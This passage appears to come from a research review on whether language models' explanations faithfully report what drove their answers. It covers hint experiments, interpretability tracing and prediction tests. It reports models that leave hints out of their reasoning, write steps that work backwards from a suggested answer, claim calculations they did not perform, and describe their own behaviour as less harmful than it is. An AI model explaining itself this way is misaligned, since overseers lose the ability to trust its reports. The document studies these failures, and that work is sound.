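But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. According to Wang and colleagues, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names, and the models could then describe the functions in words or code. Wang and colleagues' own version used functions such as 3x + 2, which takes a multiplication and then an addition.

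Familiarity may matter more. In the discussion under Ryd's study, one commenter suggested that a model can learn a behaviour as a trait of the character it plays or merely as a habit. Training text contains many descriptions of risk-takers, so training a model to take risks can in effect teach it that it is that sort of character. No familiar sort of person converts Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so a model may learn to do this without learning anything about itself that it could describe.

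The familiar-trait account can explain nearly all of these results, so none of them is a strong test of it. Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings seems to count against the account because the weights were random, but each weight still corresponds to a kind of preference that people have and talk about, even if the combination is odd. Similarly, 3x + 2 is a common sort of formula.

Model size complicates the comparison. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen models of five sizes on the characters' choices, all five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to describe its new preferences. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to report the opposite of what they did. Ryd's models had 8 and 20 billion parameters, so they might have failed to describe five simple weights too. Their failure on the lookup task is therefore weak evidence that procedures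 are especially hard to describe. But Bozoukov and colleagues got perfect reports of risk-taking from a 9-billion-parameter model, which suggests that small models can describe a familiar trait. These models come from different families, and nobody has varied size and familiarity together.

Ryd's sorting models did notably worse when they had to insert a number into an already sorted list, so they had learned little about sorting in general. Narrow training can also damage the ability to explain. After long training on chess, his models tended to answer any question about chess with a move, even though he had mixed ordinary questions and answers into the training to prevent this. Without them, the models lost the ability to explain altogether, so we can't tell whether they had anything to report.

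How training changes the network seems to affect whether a model can describe what it learned, even when it can still talk normally. Wang and colleagues found that a model could describe the function 3x + 2 after they trained a single early layer, but almost never after they trained every layer, probably because the larger change overfitted the training examples. This agrees with what Atkinson and colleagues found when they trained only the earlier layers. In another of Wang's experiments, a model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It did this almost perfectly in new cases but was poor at reporting that there was a trigger.

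The questions also differed. Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes and asked for a number for each, which is close to a forced-choice test. Ryd asked for a free report, so his models had to name subtraction unprompted. People in artificial-grammar experiments do much better when they only have to say which letter can come next, and the same may be true of models. A researcher could ask the lookup model whether it adds, subtracts or multiplies the two numbers, and compare its answers with those it gave before training. If it chose subtraction much more often after training, it would have learned something about its own procedure that it did not report when Ryd asked open questions.

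## Causes of an answer that the explanation leaves out

The loan model's written reasons left out nationality, which its training had made decisive. Researchers can also look for such omissions without training a model. They add a detail, called a planted cue, to some inputs, measure how much it changes the answers, and check whether the explanations mention it. Psychologists tested people this way decades before anyone tested language models.

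### Naming a detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise a list of word pairs and then name things such as a detergent. Some students' lists included "ocean" and "moon", a pair meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, studying the pair raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20% on average.

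Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs. But when the experimenters asked them why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned a pair. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it, or that they like the box.

Some of these reasons may have been true. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" after studying the pair and 10 in 100 say it without it, about 10 of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway. We can't tell from the experiment which 10, so we can't prove any single explanation wrong. But the students as a group left something out, because about half of the 20 would have mentioned the pair if they had all reported accurately. Nisbett and Wilson concede that a cue may often have worked only in combination with something else, so a student could be right that her mother's Tide mattered and still have left out the pair's influence.

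When asked directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports did not correspond to the real effects. For some answers, nobody reported an influence. For one answer, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered. Some may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge.

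### What an observer would guess

Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for a reason answer by judging what would plausibly lead someone to decide that way, not by remembering how they decided. If so, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same reasons.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated the woman on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence their own ratings. The table gives correlations across the five details.

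| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The participants described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but the observers' guesses were at least as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

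*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes the main criticism, which is that this comparison is confounded. It could be, because a participant who remembers exactly why she gave a rating will agree with an observer who guesses well, so their agreement doesn't show that she was guessing too. This is a good objection to the intelligence result. It is weaker for the other three ratings, where participants were wrong in much the same way as observers, although a correlation over five details is very imprecise. The 1981 paper also objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand.

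Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people can never report accurately. They asked their questions seconds or minutes after the decision, and they grant that people who had been coached, or interrupted in the middle of deciding, might do better. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They were poor at this. Most of the details they expected to matter had no effect.)

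### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) applied the design to language models, with a cue much like the position of the stockings. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as (B). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed chains of thought supporting the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

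These models reasoned in writing only when prompted to, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then answered them again with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed to that option. This happened 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not reliably higher for bigger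 models.

The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

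These percentages also depend on how the chains are judged. Young's figures come from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain relied on the hint. A second method, which began by accepting any chain that contained certain phrases, gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. Models evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without making it clear that his opinion had determined their answer. A model can mention the professor, work through the question and reach his answer, and readers may disagree about whether that counts as admitting his influence.

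The choice of hints and judging method can greatly change how often a model is found to acknowledge hints. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, nearly twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed since 2025. So no single percentage describes how often reasoning models acknowledge hints.

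A person who reads only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the chain anyway.

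Young examined only cases where the hint had changed the answer. We therefore know how often models cited the hint in those cases, but not how often they cite a hint that had no effect. The likelihood ratio requires both rates, so we can't say how strongly a citation indicates that the hint changed the answer.

### Do hints still work?

A planted hint can test a model's explanation only if it changes the model's answer. Anthropic reported that its newer models used such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. However, when researchers recently retested ten Claude models and twenty from other companies, all of them sometimes switched to a hinted wrong answer. The newer Claude models switched to hinted wrong answers less often than the older ones, and they followed hints more often when the hint was right.

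All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one. Young cites a larger gap found by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A wrong hint may conflict with the model's own working and so give it something to discuss, while a right hint just helps the working reach the correct answer. Most of these experiments use wrong hints, so they probably overestimate how often models mention helpful ones.

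Many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning. An omission could then be the summary's fault.

Researchers can also find unfaithful chains of thought without planting a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests mostly plant one known cue and look for one expected effect. It describes a method from Arcuschin and colleagues, who instead asked models questions such as whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a tidy argument each time, has given at least one argument that can't fully explain its answer. Planting a cue has the advantage of identifying a cause of the answer, which this method doesn't do.

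### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into these omissions. Any chain of thought has to leave things out, and in their view one that omits the hint may still correctly describe the part of the process it covers.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. Across all hints and datasets, at least 80% of the chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. In another test of these chains, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so some of the chains that left out the hint still affected the answer.

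Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for one model when k was 16. They take this as a sign that the model could mention the hint but often didn't.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its chains has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent chains. Someone who reads only one chain will usually see no mention. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra chains made little difference for two subtler hints. The Anthropic study also found that chains omitting the hint tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it, so lack of space is an unlikely reason for the omissions there.

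Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. It can act directly on the answer, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. They measured each route by switching one thing at a time:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original chain) − P(hinted answer | question without hint, original chain)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question without hint, chain written with hint) − P(hinted answer | question without hint, original chain)

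In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain of thought raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving out the hint but using the chain that the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 10% to 30%, an indirect effect of 20 points, even though that chain never mentions the professor who suggested the answer.

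For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three datasets. When tags gave the answer away, most of the effect was direct. Most of the effect went through the chain of thought when black squares marked the suggested option. The patient's sex had affected the thyroid diagnoses in the same way.

Zaman and Srivastava relied on another model to identify which chains mentioned the hint, and it was unreliable. By their own reading, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

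Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They have a practical reason to worry, because when they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, about 22% relied on the chain to show how the model works.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to identify all the causally important factors and how they led to the answer, but not to describe every computation. A hint that changed the answer was surely important, so by this standard a chain that omits it is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava would call the same chain incomplete. Under either label, a reader can't learn from the chain whether the professor's opinion decided the answer, or conclude from the omission that the written steps didn't contribute to it.

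### An expert whom the explanation doesn't mention

In the experiments described so far, the model wrote its reasons before its answer. Eftekharizadeh asked for the explanation after the answer. The model was given 2,116 multiple-choice questions, one at a time, each preceded by a cue. The cue was a sentence reporting that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (B), and the answer it gave was always wrong. Eftekharizadeh had tried several cues and kept this one because it changed the most answers.

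The size of the effect is a simple difference:

effect = P(expert's option | expert mentioned) − P(expert's option | no expert)

Without the expert, the models chose that option about 22% of the time. The sentence raised this by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. So the expert probably caused about three-quarters of the answers that agreed with the expert, and the models would have given the rest anyway.

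The models then had to explain their choice by completing the text "Why did you choose (B)? Because". At most 1.8% of the explanations credited the expert in three of the four models that Eftekharizadeh tested, and 6.4% did in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that the software had flagged and searched all 8,464 for mentions it had missed, finding only eight. Seven of those eight were cut off by the 48-token limit just before naming the expert, so longer explanations might have contained more mentions.

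Even the few explanations that mentioned the expert did not always show that the expert had influenced the answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 3.1% of cases when it had followed the advice and in 16.7% when it had resisted it, apparently because it was disagreeing. For Qwen3-1.7B the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%, so a mention was only weak evidence that the expert had decided the answer.

### Two computations that could produce the same explanation

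A model answers in one forward pass and explains in later ones. Suppose the expert named (B), and the model answered (B) and explained that only (B) fits the dates in the question. This could have happened in two ways.

In the first case, the model doesn't use the expert's opinion when it writes the explanation. It starts from the question and the answer (B) and argues for (B), as it might for an answer that somebody else had given. In the second case, the model does use the expert's opinion, which might lead it to argue for (B) more firmly or leave out the arguments for (C), but the explanation never mentions the expert.

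Both cases would produce the same sentence about dates. Collecting more such explanations wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because a text that doesn't mention the expert doesn't show whether the expert affected how the model wrote it. The difference matters for training models to name such causes, because in the second case the computation that produces the explanation already has the information it needs.

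A researcher could edit the prompt after the model has answered (B), so that the expert names (C) instead, and keep the model's answer the same. If the explanation changed, it would depend on the expert's sentence in some way. But the expert would now contradict the answer instead of agreeing with it, and that contradiction might have caused the change. Eftekharizadeh's experiments compare these two prompts and have the same limitation.

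### Why finding the cue inside the network isn't enough

Eftekharizadeh therefore looked at the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each point in the text. If those numbers shift in a consistent way when the expert names (C) instead of (B), the pattern of the shift is called a direction. Eftekharizadeh found such directions in all three main models, and they accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the shifts on questions not used to find them.

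So the network holds a record of which option the expert named. This is expected, since the expert's sentence is in the prompt the network reads. The record was clearest in very early layers, close to the input words, and it may not affect the explanation.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanation depends on the record by erasing the direction from the network's activity at the point where the model gives its answer. The score measures how far this shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word towards their values when the expert names the other option. A score of 0 means no shift, and 1 means a shift as large as the one caused by changing the expert's sentence.

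The strongest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, with a score of 0.0028. It was tiny but statistically reliable, and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction that resembled the network's normal activity. Many researchers would report, without further tests, that the explanation uses the model's record of the expert.

The procedure for finding the direction uses a label for each question that records which option the expert named. As another control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled these labels and ran the procedure again. The resulting direction could no longer represent the expert's choice, but erasing it still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

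The scrambled direction works like a placebo in a drug trial. If a drug reduces pain by ten points and a placebo reduces it by seven, only three points are due to the drug's ingredient. Here, most of the effect apparently came from disturbing the network with this general type of direction, regardless of what the direction represented. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the control's share of the effect must be reliably below half, and the result did not meet that criterion. The control is imperfect because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

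Another method had the same kind of problem. Eftekharizadeh copied internal activity from the pass that had produced the answer into the pass that wrote the explanation. This shifted the explanation's probabilities by 0.194, compared with 0.189 when the activity came from a run in which the expert had named a different option. Inserting activity from another pass clearly has an effect, but which expert it came from made no detectable difference.

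A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one measure when Eftekharizadeh replaced the record of the expert's choice instead of erasing it. But that change was about three times as large as the one made with the scrambled direction and about 12 times as large as the one made with the random direction. Its size alone could have led to a bigger effect.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanation's access to the cue is "not established" for the pathways tested. The experiments don't rule out access, because the model could store the expert's opinion in a form that these methods can't detect, or use it somewhere the experiments didn't test. Both computations remain possible. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

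### A cause that nobody planted

Researchers can use a planted cue to find an omission only if they think of the right cue. Tracing a network's computation can sometimes reveal a cause that nobody planted. For example, Claude described carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but tracing showed that it had used a different method. According to Barez and colleagues, part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.

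They class this as an incomplete explanation, which seems too mild. The model left out the lookup table and also described a step, carrying the 1, that the tracing showed no sign of.

Anthropic also combined tracing with a planted hint. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was calculating the square root, and the tracing showed an intermediate step that computed the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, which was too hard for it, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one.

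They then gave it a problem in which it had to multiply such a cosine by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. But in the network, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested 4 by 5, so the computation had worked backwards from the answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those instead. For the square root, it gave the correct answer whatever they suggested.

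Tracing is incomplete, so a calculation may have taken place even if researchers can't find it. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to interpret the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is too slow for checking ordinary explanations.

Most people would guess that a computer program added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the model's description would therefore be poor evidence of how it added the numbers, even if the description were true. The model would presumably have described its method in the same words if the network had carried the 1.

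## Whether an explanation helps predict the next decision

Tracing a network's computation takes hours, but a reader can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was the deciding factor. If so, it should probably judge a much younger patient with the same symptoms to be healthy. Someone who has read a faithful explanation should therefore predict the model's decisions on similar cases better than someone who has seen only its answer. (Mathews and his colleagues used a similar idea with people when they gave learners' instructions to an untrained partner.)

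### Predicting with and without the explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most cases were short descriptions of people, and the model had to judge, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether an employee would soon leave the company. The two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. The remaining cases were moral dilemmas about a self-driving car.

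For each pair, another model, the predictor, saw the original case, the answer to it and the changed case. It then predicted how the model would answer the changed case, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors and calculated:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

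If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 76% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20, so the explanations removed a fifth of the errors. Dividing by the error rate without explanations accounts for how much room there was to improve, since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most ten percentage points. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

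All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%. The very smallest models' explanations helped least, but size otherwise mattered little. The highest gain came from a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations made the predictions worse, with a gain of −30%.

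No predictor could have achieved a gain of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78%. The gain from its explanations was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

### A principle that failed when the sexes were swapped

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That may be a little too strong, since the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

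One of these cases was a dilemma about a car whose brakes had failed. It could drive straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the same choice if the men and women swapped places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction and then chose to swerve after the swap, and neither model's explanation mentioned sex.

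The men died in both versions, so their sex is the obvious explanation. But each model answered each version only once, and a model that was almost equally likely to give either answer could have switched by chance. Asking both versions many times would show whether the switch was due to the men's sex or to chance.

Models don't seem to be especially misleading about sensitive characteristics in general. When they judged people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the person in the changed case had a different education or occupation, but not if the person had a different race, sex or age.

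A model's stated confidence gives readers some idea of which explanations to trust. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points when it reported high confidence, 9 when it reported medium and 3 when it reported low. Smaller models did not show this pattern consistently. Across all the models, answers given with higher confidence were not more often correct.

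### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation can help predict a model's next decision even if it contains nothing about how the model decided. The predictors often wrongly predicted that the answer would change. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, it did so in 20%. Almost any text that makes the original answer sound well founded might reduce this error in a similar way.

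Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same case. They also excluded predictors from either model's family.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with a borrowed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
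| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Explanations from other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. A model's own explanation was still better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

The researchers take this small advantage as evidence of self-knowledge. The other model had seen the same case and answer, so its explanation could have included anything that follows from them. If a model's own explanation is more useful, it must contain something about that model that an outsider could not infer from the case and answer.

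In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her salary and post were low for someone of her age and education. When the case was changed so that she had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 judged that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second judgment when they read that model's explanation, but not when they read the other model's.

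### Self-knowledge or a general policy

One less impressive explanation of the advantage is that most of the models reasoned before answering, so they could have drawn on reasoning that the other model never saw. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models don't reason in this way and still had one, though theirs was the smallest. GPT-5.2 also kept an advantage when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

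The advantage could also come from the explanations' style. A model that writes cautiously may also decide cautiously, so a predictor could use the tone without learning anything from the reasons. To test this, researchers could have a third model rewrite all the explanations in one style, keeping the reasons the same, and see whether the advantage remains.

A more serious possibility is that the model states a general policy. GPT-5.2 may use a general rule that new employees are the most likely to leave, both when it judges the employee and when it is asked for an explanation, even if it has no access to how it reached this particular answer. It might give the same explanation for a "yes" that came from Sonnet. Similarly, *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can by working out what it would answer, without representing anything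 about how it arrives at that answer.

A researcher could ask GPT-5.2, in a separate conversation, how it generally judges whether employees will leave, and give the predictors that statement instead of the explanation. If the predictors did just as well with it, the advantage from the explanation would not be evidence that the model can report on individual decisions. In a summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that models may only have learned facts about themselves during training.

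Models may not know even their own general tendencies very well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact test questions and asked them to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Across situations, the correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behaviour averaged 0.24. It was 0.28 when the same models made predictions about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the researchers used the average of other models' predictions about themselves.

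Averaging probably helped the other models' predictions by removing noise. But a fairer comparison leads to much the same conclusion, because each model's predictions matched its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they matched other models' behaviour. Models did consistently report less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour, not reasons for a decision, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. GPT-5.2 can reveal its views about employees without knowing anything about itself as an AI system. But their result does make it less likely that the advantage comes from a model's general ability to observe itself.

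Experiments with specially trained models have had mixed results on whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Would this change your answer?*, two small models learned to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a trained model explained its own current behaviour better than another model could.

### Human judges and AI judges

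The predictors in these experiments are language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, instead had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of only about 5% by Mayne's formula. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

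The participants' comments help explain why. They predicted well when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. At other times, a persuasive detail led them to drop a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

Hong and Roth also used two AI judges. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Similarly, explanations removed about a third of the errors of Mayne's three weaker predictors but only about a quarter of the errors of the two stronger ones, which could already predict more without explanations. The gain therefore depends on both the explanation and its reader, so researchers can't compare gains from studies that used different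 judges.

An AI judge may ignore the explanation and classify the text itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had judges predict how other models would classify texts, for example when sorting biographies by profession. The models had misclassified half of these texts, so a judge that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several sets of texts, judges that were given only the category names, without explanations, scored above 70%, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the models.

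Explanations added little to this, and their content hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another's listed words such as "Ph.D." and "professor" as signs of someone who wasn't a dentist. The judges scored the same with both. So a small gain may mean that the judge didn't need the explanation or didn't use it, rather than that the explanation was unfaithful.

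Explanations can also help by revealing information about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three small models on questions about Wikipedia passages. A model's chain of thought improved an AI judge's predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while its after-the-fact explanations improved them by only 3 to 4. In one case, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would find no answer to a question about the Office of Eastern Medicine.

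An explanation can help a judge predict a model's decision by pointing out something any careful reader of the passage could have noticed. When the judge used the Llama model's chains of thought to predict the other two models' decisions, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own decisions. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that had not written the chains.

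### Asking for the edit that would flip the answer

Researchers can remove the need for a judge by asking the model to write the changed case. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with ten Llama and Qwen models. In one task, a model labelled a film review as positive or negative, edited the review as little as possible to change its own label, and then labelled the edited version. If the label changed, the model had correctly identified something that would alter its decision.

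Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. In another version, the model had to name the key evidence for its label and then edit that evidence. This made its edits more plausible, since they were smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, since they changed the label less often.

A successful edit is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could succeed just by knowing what negative reviews look like. For example, changing "a delight" to "a bore" would flip almost any competent model's label. Larger models may simply know better what negative reviews look like. Edits that flip the model's own label but leave other models' labels unchanged would be more informative.

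Models can also be wrong about how a very simple edit will affect their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When the researchers showed the models both versions and asked whether the change would alter their answer, both answered no.

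If only 5% of edits change a model's answers, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore give credit only for doing better than a baseline of this kind.

### Predicting a decision and describing how it was made

An explanation can predict decisions well without describing the computation behind them. *Would this change your answer?* reports that Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. It wrote that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the values run from 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

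The explanation "The names misled it" is good in the sense that it predicts what will happen when the names change. Another model arrived at it by experimenting on Gemma without examining its internals. But the explanation leaves open how the names affected the network, and many different computations would have produced the same result.

Even a false description of the computation can predict every answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, a method that gives the right sum for any pair of numbers, but the network apparently added them in a different way.

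Conversely, a true explanation may be useless for prediction. In one dilemma where both choices would kill five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation wouldn't help anyone predict the next choice, so it would produce no gain. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell whether such an explanation is faithful. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the model the same question many times and see whether its answers varied.

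False explanations are hardest to detect when two features are correlated. Suppose a model judges employees by salary, but its explanation cites seniority. Senior employees usually earn more, so someone who believes the explanation will usually predict the model's decisions correctly. An executive with a very low salary would expose the mistake, but Mayne and colleagues deliberately avoided such combinations because they don't occur in the data. This makes their test better for measuring how useful explanations are in ordinary cases, but worse for identifying which of two correlated features the model uses, since that requires invented cases like the low-paid executive.

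## Training models to report what moved their decisions

When a model changes its answer to match a teacher's opinion and doesn't mention the teacher, it may have no information that the opinion mattered. Or it may have the information and leave it out because nobody has trained it to include it. The greengrocer's apprentice could be in either position. Asking him more firmly won't help if he can't tell that the yellow patch guides him, but practice with feedback might be enough if he talks about hollow sounds only because that is how people talk about melons.

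*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to what moved their decisions, because a model writes its explanations by the same process as its answers and has no information about how that process went. Training a model to report what moved its decisions can test this, but success wouldn't prove that the model had access beforehand. Training might have created that access, or the model might have learned to make accurate reports from evidence that anyone could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported how random its word choice had been set to be, apparently by reading the style of the text it had just written.

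In philosophy, privileged access gives someone information about themselves that an observer lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that language models have such access as mixed. After Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model, it seemed to predict its own behaviour using information an observer did not have. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than other models' answers did.

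### Rewarding a match between influence and mention

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to mention whatever had changed their answers. The questions were about everyday social situations, or about whether one sentence follows from another. The procedure for each question was:

1. Record the model's answer to the original question.
2. Insert a single word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C, and record the new answer.
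3. Have the model explain the new answer.
4. Note whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation contains it.
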